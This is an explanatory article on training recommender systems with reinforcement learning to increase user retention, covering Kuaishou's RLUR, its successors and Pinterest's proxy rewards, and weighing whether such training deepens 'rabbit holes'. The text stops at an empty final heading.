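# Reinforcement learning for long-term retention in recommender systems and the rabbit-hole problem

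## How a feed becomes a sequence of decisions, and what "rabbit hole" means

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large collection to show a particular person. Such systems order the videos on TikTok and YouTube, the posts on X and the films on a Netflix home screen. Early recommenders in the 1990s predicted how a reader would rate an article (Castells and Jannach, *Recommender Systems*, 2023). Later ones mostly predict behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time and purchases. Some companies have since trained recommenders on whether people return to the app (retention) or keep paying for a subscription (renewal). The usual method is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which decisions bring the highest total reward over time.

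Critics of these feeds often say that users fall into "rabbit holes" one recommendation at a time. Training a system on return visits might worsen this problem if gripping or upsetting material brings people back. It might also reduce the problem, because people who regret the time they spend on an app sometimes delete it. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing something about how a feed works and defining "rabbit hole" more precisely than the public debate has.

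### From a library to a ranked list

Most large recommenders follow the same five steps, according to *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report by the research firm Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The system takes the available items, removes those that break the platform's rules, selects candidates the user might like, ranks them by predicted interest, and adjusts the order, for instance to keep similar items apart.

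X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops any more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, including a like, a reply and a repost. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. Further rules then lower the scores of some posts, such as those from accounts the user does not follow, and the system inserts advertisements.

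The probability of each reaction is a forecast, whereas its weight is the platform's judgment of what that reaction is worth, as Li and Gao point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 20% of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.38. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 5% and 50%, scores about 0.37 and ranks just below it. In August 2026 X published new weights, with a reply at 5.0. Using that figure and keeping the other two weights the same changes the scores to 0.21 and about 0.33, so the second post now ranks higher, although the predictions about the user haven't changed.

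The user then reacts or scrolls on, and the platform logs the result. Engineers use those logs to retrain the models, so responses to today's feed shape later ones. The logs are imperfect training data. Castells and Jannach note that a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item. Similarly, someone may watch a video to the end and regret it. The logs also cover only what the system showed.

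### Looking past the next click

A recommender that scores posts by the reactions to each one alone is myopic, meaning that it maximises the immediate response to each recommendation and ignores what happens later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the traditional approach and optimising long-term engagement, typically through reinforcement learning, as a growing trend.

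The long-term approach treats a feed as a chain of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, and it has only a few terms. Suppose Ana opens a video app on a Tuesday evening.

- The **state** is what the system has on record about her at that moment: she finished two pasta videos, skipped a news clip, and has been in the app for twelve minutes.
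- The **action** is what the system does next. It may be one video or a whole list. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, it is a setting of the weights in the ranking formula.
- The **reward** is a number that the designers attach to the outcome, such as the minutes Ana watches, or 1 if she opens the app again the next day and 0 if she does not.
- The **policy** is the rule that turns any state into an action. Training adjusts the policy.
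- The **trajectory** is the ordered record of what Ana saw, what she did and whether she returned.

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose trajectories earn the most reward in total, with later rewards marked down. If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, the quantity to maximise is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 everything after the first term vanishes and the recommender is myopic. At γ = 0.9 a reward one step ahead counts for 90% of its value, and a reward ten steps ahead for about 35%.

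In this example, each step is one evening and the reward is minutes watched. An alarming clip would hold Ana for five minutes tonight but leave her uneasy, and she would stay away for the next two evenings. A recipe would hold her for three minutes tonight, and she would come back on both evenings for four minutes each. The myopic recommender picks the clip. With γ at 0.9, the clip's total is still 5, while the recipe's is 3 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 9.84, so the far-sighted recommender picks the recipe. But if the clip instead leaves Ana anxious for updates, and she returns on both evenings for five minutes each, its total rises to 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. The far-sighted recommender then picks the clip by a wider margin than the myopic one did. The total includes the minutes Ana watches when she returns, but not her reason for returning. Much of the dispute about retention training is over which of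 these two reactions is more common among users.

What a system optimizes also depends on where the trajectory ends. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for web-scale recommendation, is designed for long-term engagement, but each episode ends when the user leaves the platform, so return visits don't count toward the total reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) continues the trajectory across sessions and counts the return time, which is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Both systems use reinforcement learning, but only the second, at Kuaishou, uses it to target retention.

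### Four meanings of "rabbit hole"

Researchers, journalists and regulators use the phrase for at least four things.

**Narrowing** is an increase in the share of the feed devoted to one topic. For example, a man watches a few cooking videos, and within a week cooking grows from a tenth of his feed to four fifths. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) uses "rabbit hole" in roughly this sense, for the collapse of mainstream recommendations into narrow and specialised ones.

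**Escalation** is growing intensity within a topic. For example, a woman's feed might contain the same proportion of running videos in March as in January, but with clips of people racing on stress fractures in place of beginners' training plans. The Pattrn report defines a rabbit hole as the recommendation of ever more extreme content over time, and reserves "filter bubble" for narrowing. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) credits the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci with one of the earliest statements, in 2018, of the idea that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme content to keep people engaged.

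**Stickiness** is how hard it is to get a topic out of a feed after the user has stopped engaging with it. For example, a student might watch videos about insomnia during exams, then sleep well afterwards and scroll past any more that appear, yet a month later they still fill a sixth of her feed. In a Washington Post analysis of the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), mental health videos were stickier than many other kinds.

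**Heavier use** means more time or more frequent visits, whatever the content. For example, a commuter might go from opening an app twice a day to nine times a day and still see the same mixture of football, comedy and news. The European Commission (2026) raised a similar concern in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, where it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. Its investigation also covers a "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, which SCL, a technology-law society, mentions separately in *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*.

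Any one of these can occur without the others. The cooking feed narrows, but nothing in it becomes more extreme, and it may broaden again within a day if the man loses interest. The running feed escalates without narrowing. A retention reward most directly encourages heavier use, because it rewards the system when users return more often. Whether narrowing, escalation or stickiness also follows is an empirical question.

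In real data too, whether a platform has rabbit holes can depend on which sense of the term is meant. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, studied the YouTube recommendations of 1,639 American users in the autumn of 2020. They looked separately for "content rabbit holes", in which recommendations resemble the current video, and "radicalization pathways", in which recommendations become both narrower and more extreme. They found strong evidence of content rabbit holes but, on average, none of radicalization pathways. The range of ideology narrowed as people followed the recommendations, but the recommendations drifted towards moderately conservative material for both Democrats and Republicans. The influence of earlier videos also faded fast, with the last two mattering most, which suggests little stickiness within a session.

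### Measuring intensity

Narrowing is the easier content change to measure because it needs only topic labels and a count. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a formal test of this type, in which a user has "tunnel vision" when the share of their exposure going to any one aspect of an event exceeds a set threshold. Le Merrer and colleagues avoid labels by comparing an account's recommendations with those a brand-new account receives.

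Measuring escalation requires a scale from mild to severe, and there is no agreed one. The measures that platforms publish mostly count rule-breaking. YouTube's "violative view rate", for example, is the estimated percentage of views that are of videos that break its policies. The Pattrn report objects that this rate doesn't measure severity, so a feed could move from mildly misleading videos to dangerous ones while the rate stayed the same. The rate would also miss any escalation that stops just short of breaking the rules.

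Researchers have used audiences to measure the slant of political videos. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) looked up who had tweeted about each video and counted the well-known liberal (L) and conservative (C) figures those people followed. The video's slant is (C − L)/(C + L), which runs from −1 to +1. If the tweeters followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals between them, the video scores +0.5, in the team's centre-right band. The method can score thousands of videos without anyone watching them. But because the score depends only on who shares a video, a dry lecture and a furious rant shared by the same people get the same score. The method also has no obvious counterpart for videos about dieting, self-harm or grief.

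The remaining option is judgment by human reviewers or automated classifiers. Reviewers often disagree about whether material violates a policy, and their backgrounds affect their ratings. The Pattrn report notes this and recommends that platforms publish how far their raters agree. Classifiers trained on those ratings reproduce the disagreement. They are also weak in this setting, since much of the harmful material still in a feed is there because the platform's existing classifiers missed it. Outsiders cannot simply use a platform's own labels either. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's code receives labels such as "spam" and "low quality" from the company's language model, Grok, and that the released code does not define them.

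### The algorithm, the user and the supply of content

Suppose that a good scale existed, and that the dieting videos a teenager watched had become measurably harsher over three months. The change could have three causes. The algorithm may have ranked harsher videos higher than her behaviour warranted. She may have picked the harsher videos herself whenever the feed offered a choice. Or creators may have started posting harsher videos, which almost any feed would have passed on. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues write in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* that YouTube's effect has been so hard to study because user behaviour and creator behaviour both confound it.

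Brown and colleagues used random assignment to separate the first two causes. Some participants clicked on whichever recommended video interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking the first one. Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other users, but only in the free-choice group, so the team attributed the gap mainly to the users. Both groups drew on the same stock of videos, so supply can't explain the difference between them, but the experiment didn't measure supply's effect. The team names the availability of content as another influence on what people encounter.

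Recommendations can also change what a person wants, which Carroll and colleagues call a preference shift, but one session is too short to reveal this. A choice that looks like the user's own in June may partly result from what the algorithm showed in March. Carroll and colleagues add that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, partly because more content exists for them, so a system trained over a long horizon has an incentive to steer people towards those tastes. The three causes then reinforce one another. Haroon and colleagues point out that even detailed records of real browsing don't let researchers separate the algorithm's influence from the user's.

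Any estimate of the algorithm's share also depends on the feed chosen for comparison, and no feed is neutral. Even a strictly chronological feed favours frequent posters and people in nearby time zones, as the Pattrn report notes.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Because of these difficulties, researchers rely on several kinds of evidence about rabbit holes, none of which can replace the others. The Pattrn report sorts methods by the insight they yield: speculative (what would happen if certain assumptions held), descriptive (what did happen) and causal (what a particular design choice brought about). Access matters as much as method, because only a platform, or someone working with it, can run an experiment inside the live system. Outsiders who observe a feed can establish how it behaves, but rarely why. Published code only partly fills this gap. Bekavac and Mayer could see which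 reactions X's 2025 system predicted, but not which ones it rewarded, because the weights in use were missing.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published system reports and code | What did the engineers reward, and which metrics moved? | Companies choose what to publish, and seldom describe how the content changed |
| Mathematical models | Under which assumptions does a reward for returning favour stronger content? | Real users may not fit the assumptions |
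| Simulations and offline tests | What would a given policy do to simulated users? | The simulated users behave as their designers or past data dictate |
| Randomised experiments | What difference did a change make, compared with a control group that kept the old version? | Trials are often short and cover only the outcomes someone chose to measure |
| Automated account audits | What does the platform recommend to a scripted account with a fixed viewing rule? | Few people may behave like the script |
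| Viewing records of real users | What did people watch, and how did they reach it? | Algorithm, choice and supply remain mixed together |
| Company documents, court filings and regulators' findings | What did the company measure, know and decide? | Litigants and officials select the documents to support a case |

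## Rewarding the return itself: Kuaishou's system step by step

Most early reinforcement-learning recommenders were rewarded for total clicks or minutes over a sequence of recommendations, with no separate reward for a return visit. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Google ran on YouTube. It chose among millions of videos and credited each choice with the clicks or watch time that followed, giving less weight to later engagement.

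The team had to train it on logs of what older systems had shown, and such logs contain more examples of the items those systems favored. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one of their simulations, with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Software trained on those logs without correction recommended each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure, so it recommended the items worth 5 and 6 most often and the best item less than 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' correction multiplies each logged example by the new policy's chance of picking the item, divided by the old policy's chance. With this correction, the software found the best item. Kuaishou's engineers later faced a harder form of the same problem, because return visits take hours or days to reach the logs.

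*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), also from Google, estimated the long-term value of whole lists and again judged success by engagement. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Zou, Song and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, put the return visit into the reward. Their recommender earned points for clicks, further scrolling and quick returns. The points for returning were a constant divided by the time between visits. With the constant set at 1, a return after half a day earns 2 points and a return after two days earns half a point. The team tested the idea on synthetic data and shopping logs, without live customers.

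*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) described a system at Kuaishou that maximised watch time over a session while protecting shares, downloads and comments. The company had already launched it in full. In 2023, Cai and colleagues changed the target from time spent in a session to the time between sessions. Kuaishou also fully deployed their algorithm, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention). Work on in-session rewards has continued. *RecoMind* raised the number of watch events by 8.85% in a test on 40 million users, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the method YouTube used.

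### Eight weights and six videos

RLUR makes one decision each time the app requests more videos. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, and the videos from the previous three requests with the user's reactions to them. It also includes the context of the request and the features of the candidate videos.

The action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4. They apply to predictions that separate models have already made about eight kinds of response to each candidate video: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to a personal page. A video's score is the weighted sum of these predictions, as in X's formula, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. Unlike X's formula, RLUR sets new weights at every request. It draws them at random from a bell curve around the values the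 policy computes, so the logs contain results from slightly different weights.

### A reward that arrives hours later

Suppose Ana, the video-app user from the earlier example, makes 30 requests on Tuesday evening and closes the app. Her first 29 requests earn a return reward of zero. The thirtieth receives the return time, once she opens the app again and the system can measure it. A long return time is bad for the company, so training treats it as a cost and minimises

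T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the present session, T₂ the gap after the next session, and so on.

A neural network known as the retention critic estimates how much of this cost lies ahead. Write Q(s, a) for its estimate when the state is s and the policy chooses weights a. Training reduces the squared error

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ′Q(s′, a′)])²

where r is the return reward for this request, s′ and a′ are the state and weights at the next request, and γ′ is the discount for this one step. Suppose the critic estimates 50 hours at Ana's 29th request and 46 hours at her 30th. No reward falls between the two, so the estimates ought to agree, and the squared error is (50 − 46)² = 16. Training pulls the 50 towards 46. Over many sessions, corrections like this carry information about the return back from the last request to the earlier ones. The policy then shifts towards weights with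 lower estimated cost.

Cai and colleagues set γ′ to 1 within a session and to 0.95 at its end. If they applied the 0.95 discount at every request, then at Ana's first request, the return time after her 30 requests would count for only 23% of its value, and the next return time, after another 30 requests, for 5%. Choices early in a long session would barely reflect whether she came back. With no discount within the session, the coming return time counts in full at every request, the following one at 95% and the tenth at 63%. They found that 0.95 outperformed the other values they tried.

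Return time doesn't measure how long a session lasts. Someone who checks the app for one minute every hour has gaps of about an hour, while someone who watches for three hours each evening has gaps of 21 hours. The frequent checker scores better on return time, even though the evening viewer spends far longer in the app.

### Scoring a return against a prediction

Weekends and public events affect when people return, whatever the recommender shows them. To reduce this noise, RLUR divides the actual return time by a predicted one. The team takes the 60th percentile of all return times as a threshold, and a model predicts each user's chance of returning before it. By Markov's inequality, a user's average return time must be at least the threshold multiplied by the chance of returning later than the threshold. RLUR uses that lower bound as its prediction:

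score = actual return time ÷ [threshold × (1 − predicted chance of returning within it)]

with a maximum of 3. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the threshold is 24 hours and Ana has a predicted 0.6 chance of returning within it. Her bound is 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 hours.

| Ana returns after | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 hours | 4.8 ÷ 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 19.2 hours | 19.2 ÷ 9.6 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 40 ÷ 9.6 = 4.17, above the maximum | 3 |

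For an occasional user with a predicted chance of 0.2, the bound is 19.2 hours. A return after 19.2 hours then gets a penalty of 1, half of Ana's penalty for the same gap.

Skipping an evening raises Ana's score, but every gap longer than 28.8 hours gets the maximum of 3, so the system is penalized no more for a month's absence than for one of a day and a half. This matters for rabbit holes because it limits how far the reward can discourage material that people regret.

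### The rest of the machinery

Cai and colleagues found that engagement and quick returns tend to go together, so they added an immediate reward for engagement at each request to guide training alongside the return signal. This reward is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares across the six videos. A separate critic estimates its future total, which keeps the frequent engagement signals from interfering with the rare return signal.

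The engagement critic also adds a bonus for unfamiliar user histories to encourage exploration. To calculate the bonus, the team randomly initializes two networks and trains one to imitate the other. The trained network makes larger errors on histories that are rare in the data, so the size of the error measures novelty.

The policy then minimises the estimated return cost minus the estimated engagement, each with a weight of 1. The two terms may still have unequal influence, because a return scores at most 3, whereas six videos can easily bring in a minute of watch time, or 60 points before any rescaling. RLUR therefore trains for both retention and engagement, and its results don't show what rewarding returns alone would do.

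Highly active users return quickly anyway, and their habits differ from those of occasional users. The team trained a separate policy for each group so that active users would not dominate the learning.

The last component deals with the delay. By the time Ana's return reaches the logs, further training has already changed the policy that ranked her videos. A common remedy penalises a new policy for departing from the old one, but here it either failed to stabilise the training or slowed the learning. The team's "soft regularisation" multiplies the policy's loss on each example by

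exp(max{λ(log p − log p_b), 0})

where p is the current policy's probability density for the logged weights, p_b is the older policy's, and λ is 1.5. If the current policy is twice as likely to choose those weights, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If it is less likely to choose them, the factor is 1. Experience from settings that the policy has since moved away from therefore counts for relatively less.

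### Results offline and in the live app

The team first tested RLUR on simulated users. It built the simulator from KuaiRand, a public dataset of short-video session logs, with modules that predict how users react, when they leave and on which of the next ten days they return. The team compared RLUR with methods including the cross-entropy method (CEM), a widely used way to search for good ranking weights, and TD3, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm.

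| Method | Average return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 0.592 |
| RLUR, retention critic only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| RLUR, retention critic only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 0.601 |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

With γ = 0, the system counts only the return after the current session. In the simulator, counting later returns as well shortened the average gap between sessions by 0.040 days, or about an hour. The remaining components, which handle the delayed reward, shortened it by another 0.069 days, or about an hour and 40 minutes, which is more than counting later returns did.

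In the live app, the team randomly assigned users to RLUR or CEM. RLUR's lead over CEM in retention and daily users grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, so a two-week trial would have missed most of the effect. After day 100, app opens were 0.450% higher under RLUR, daily active users 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues treat gains of 0.01% in retention and 0.1% in daily users as statistically significant on a platform of this kind.

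For a person who opens the app ten times a day, 0.450% amounts to one extra visit about every three weeks. The total is large because the app has so many users. *SWIM* (2026), which describes a later Kuaishou system, reports that the main feed has over 400 million daily users, and 0.2% of 400 million is 800,000 people. It is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding returns, because RLUR's whole method of learning differed from CEM's.

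All four figures from the live experiment count visits or visitors, so they are evidence of slightly heavier use. The team did not report which topics grew, whether the videos became more intense, how long a topic kept appearing after users lost interest, or how people felt about the extra visits. The design assumed that retention reflects user satisfaction, but the experiment had no independent measure of satisfaction to test that assumption.

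### Could eight weights produce an escalation?

RLUR can only change how much each kind of predicted response counts. It can't pick videos one by one, which is how someone would deliberately lead a runner from beginners' training plans to clips of people racing on stress fractures.

A heavier weight on comments could move a racing clip above a training plan, much as X's new weights reversed the order of the two posts in the earlier example. But it would also raise the scores of all other candidates that attract comments, including football arguments and requests for recipe tips.

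To move users gradually from mild videos to intense ones, RLUR would have to distinguish the two, favour intense videos at the right moments, and link that sequence to shorter gaps between later visits. Its horizon is long enough, since later returns keep most of their value. But no input measures intensity, although the identities of recent videos and the features of candidates may correlate with it. Because RLUR's control is also coarse, a planned, video-by-video progression is unlikely.

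The system could still make feeds more intense in a cruder way. If heavier weights on comments or long views bring some users back sooner, training will raise those weights for them. If intense videos also attract more comments and long views, more intense videos will appear in their feeds, even though no part of the system represents intensity. None of the eight predictions covers displeasure, and no weight can fall below zero, so the policy has no direct way to demote upsetting material. Researchers use mathematical models to study whether rewarding returns also creates an incentive to change what users want.

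YouTube's 2018 recommender had fine control over which videos it showed, but its reward was based on engagement. RLUR was rewarded when users returned, though it had only coarse control over recommendations. A system that combined fine control with a reward for return would be better able to learn to escalate its recommendations, and researchers have since designed several such systems.

### Designs that choose items

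*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) learns its reward from comparisons between user histories instead of using a hand-written formula. A "teacher", either a person or a program with a fixed rule, compares two histories and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active. A model then learns a reward for each step that reproduces those choices. If the learned rewards add up to 2 over one history and 1 over the other, the model gives a 73% chance that the teacher prefers the first. The recommender selects items by comparing its output with a numerical description of each item.

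The teacher supplies the "human preferences" in this method. The users whose histories are compared have no input, and the team treats their growing activity as a sign of satisfaction, so a user who kept returning to distressing news out of worry would count as a success.

Other researchers have used decision transformers, which replace trial and error with prediction. A decision transformer is a neural network trained on stored trajectories to predict the next recommendation from the state and the total reward that followed. Engineers then specify a high reward, and the network produces recommendations like those that preceded high rewards in the data. In *User Retention-oriented Recommendation with Decision Transformer* (2023), Zhao, Zou and colleagues used the number of days a user logged in over the following week as the reward, and a list of items as the action. They tested the method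 on records from iQiyi, a Chinese video service, and on a public collection of film ratings, for which they measured retention by the month.

With this approach, the network may learn what devoted users watch instead of what brings people back, because devoted users log in on most days whatever the feed contains. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) added click-through rate as another target and let the balance between clicks and returns depend on the user's characteristics. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version for several objectives at once. Zhao's and Liu's teams tested their methods on stored datasets, which cannot show how a user would respond to an unfamiliar sequence of recommendations.

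### Spreading the return over a session

Generative flow networks offer another way to connect a return with the recommendations that preceded it. In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) treat a session as a path from one user state to the next. Training aims to make each path's probability proportional to its reward. In the live version of their system, GFN4Retention, the return part of the reward is 1 divided by the gap before the user returns. If two sessions have equal engagement but one leads to a return after 12 hours and the other after 24, the policy should produce the 12-hour session twice as often. A flow network therefore keeps more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, which would aim only for the best path.

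The method works through a balance condition at every step:

F(s) × P(s′ | s) = F(s′) × B(s | s′)

Here F is the "flow" through a state, P is the probability of moving from state s to s′, and B is the probability that s′ came from s. At the end of the session, F must equal the return reward. Enforcing the condition one step at a time carries that reward back to each earlier recommendation. The full version multiplies the return reward by e^(α × total engagement), where α sets how much engagement matters.

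In a simulation, users took 4.7% longer to return when the system was trained on returns alone, with engagement removed from the reward. Return times also lengthened when α was set well above or below 1.

GFN4Retention, like RLUR, set ranking weights in its live test, which covered two stages of a large video platform's ranking process. Next-day retention rose by 0.015% at the first stage tested and by a statistically insignificant 0.002% at the other. It rose more among less active users, by 0.069% and 0.056%. Watch time rose by 0.558% and 0.224%, far more than overall retention did.

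The team argues against click-based training on the grounds that addictive content appeals to users at first but they quickly tire of it. It presents long-term metrics such as retention as the remedy, which works only if users do tire of such content.

### Deployed successors

*AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023), RLUR's closest successor, keeps return time as the reward and ranking weights as the action. It was designed to cope with changes in user behaviour unrelated to the policy. On the short-video platform in the study, the average chance that a user would return the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in the next. Comments were three times as frequent at 8 a.m. as at 3 a.m. A policy trained on one week's data could therefore perform badly in another week.

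AURO adds a network that groups states with similar estimated value, which gives the policy a signal when its performance changes. It also generates several settings of the weights and keeps the one with the best estimated value, to limit the damage from a bad experiment. The team fully launched AURO after a two-week test with about 25 million active users a day. Compared with RLUR, AURO raised seven-day retention by 0.014%, click-through by 0.33% and comments by 0.84%. The test did not separate comments made in delight from those made in quarrels, but "unlike" responses fell, which counts against the idea that AURO gained comments mainly by annoying people.

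Later papers on the Kuaishou family of systems report retention as an outcome, but the systems don't use return time as their reward. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes RLIV-UA, which rewards the long-run relationship between a user and a creator. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a recommender at Kwai Brazil that generates candidate videos directly, with separate components for watch time, shares and new material. *SWIM* selects one list from about 70, using a measure learned from whole sessions.

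| System | Main training target | Change in retention | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFN4Retention, first ranking stage | Return gap and watch time | Next-day +0.015% | Watch time +0.558% |
| AURO, compared with RLUR | Return time | Seven-day +0.014% | Time in app +0.026% |
| RLIV-UA, short-video feed | User–creator relationship | Weekly +0.021% | Time in app +0.083% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec | Watch time, shares, new material | Next-day +0.12%, seven-day +0.19% | Time in app +0.37% |
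| SWIM | Session-level feedback | Seven-day +0.048% | Time in app +0.351% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each system replaced a different predecessor and the tests covered different users and periods. Some of the claims about these gains are also overstated. The RLIV-UA paper equates a 0.02% gain in retention with millions of additional active users, but even with a billion users, 0.02% is only 200,000 people.

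Time spent rose by a larger percentage than retention in every row. The systems without an explicit return reward also raised retention, so removing return time from the reward would not remove the pressure towards heavier use. A company can also train on retention without waiting for users to return. Pinterest does this by using quicker signals, as described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

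## Proxy rewards for retention and subscription renewal

Kuaishou can train on return time because it has many users and they usually come back within days. Companies more often use a proxy reward, a signal that appears quickly and predicts retention, such as a saved post or a finished series. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, the paper on Pinterest's system, gives three reasons not to train directly on return visits: they are sparse, they arrive late, and it is hard to tell which of the many earlier recommendations led to them.

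The effects are also tiny. On a subscription service, most changes to a recommender move retention too little to detect except in very large experiments, writes Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω / τ²

Here τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the outcome across users, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew each month and a better recommender would raise that to 95.05%. Then ω is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and τ is 0.0005, so each group needs about 2.3 million people. An experiment needs far fewer if it measures a proxy that responds more strongly to recommendations. Chou's method combines retention and the proxy, giving more weight to retention as the experiment grows and more to the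 proxy as the proxy's quality improves.

Training a recommender on the full long-term reward can mean waiting several weeks for it, while a quicker proxy reflects the long-term goal imperfectly. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, 2025) describes a method that estimates the long-term reward and revises the estimate as partial results come in. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method beat both waiting for the full reward and relying on short-term proxies.

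### Choosing and checking a proxy

The usual way to find a proxy is to search old logs for behaviour that precedes more frequent visits. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Google researchers compared people who had started with the same visiting frequency and looked for viewing patterns that predicted who would visit more often five months later. One was variety in what people consumed. The researchers then added these patterns to the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender.

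Matching people on their starting frequency reduces the risk of mistaking the habits of devoted users for the cause of their return, a risk that also arose with decision transformers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities, who broadly agreed that this kind of bias should be expected in proxies drawn from logs. At the music service Pandora, researchers compared estimates from several log-based methods with the results of a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements. The methods often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

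A stronger check is whether the changes that raised saves in earlier randomised tests also raised retention. If they did, a company has better grounds for rewarding saves, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to check this well. The workshop's participants also found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the early effect on the outcome itself. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision to launch or reject a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The effects could still have been growing after two weeks, however. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size.

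### Pinterest's pivot days

Pinterest is an app for collecting images, called Pins, for purposes such as planning a meal or a room. To find its proxies, the company's engineers looked for people whose habits had changed. They took a "pivot day" for each user and kept those who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before it. They counted a user as a success if the user was active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. About 4% of the low-engagement users met this standard.

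To find out what those users had done differently on the pivot day, the engineers divided each count by the number of Pins the person saw, then subtracted that person's median rate over the previous two weeks. They divided by Pins seen because a long evening on the app raises all the counts. Suppose Ana normally saves 2 of every 100 Pins she sees. If she sees 300 on her pivot day, saving 6 gives her a score of zero for saving, and saving 15 gives her 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03.

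They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to pick out the successes. On new data it reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, meaning it ranked a future success above a user who wasn't one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to forecast individuals reliably, but the engineers only needed the model to narrow a long list of signals for live testing.

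Saves, browsing through related Pins, and deep engagement across varied topics all predicted more activity later. Clicks and light browsing over many topics seemed to as well, but the association turned negative once the engineers adjusted for the number of Pins seen. Because deep engagement with several topics was a good sign, these data gave Pinterest no reason to narrow a feed to a single topic.

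In a separate step-by-step analysis of sessions, people on the home feed went on to an average of 4.45 more feed views before leaving. The average was 7.36 after a closeup, which is a tap that enlarges a Pin, and 7.80 after a closeup and a save. The median user came back about 2.2 hours sooner after a session of more than five minutes than after a shorter one, and about 2.7 hours sooner when the cutoff was 20 minutes.

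The engineers inferred a causal chain from these results: deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns and so to retention. They describe the evidence as observational rather than causal, and users' existing needs could also explain it. Someone who is renovating a kitchen will enlarge and save more Pins, browse for longer and come back sooner, whatever the ranking. The separate correlations also don't establish the whole chain, because saving could correlate with long sessions, and long sessions with early returns, without saving causing anyone to return.

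### Rewarding depth in the "rabbit hole"

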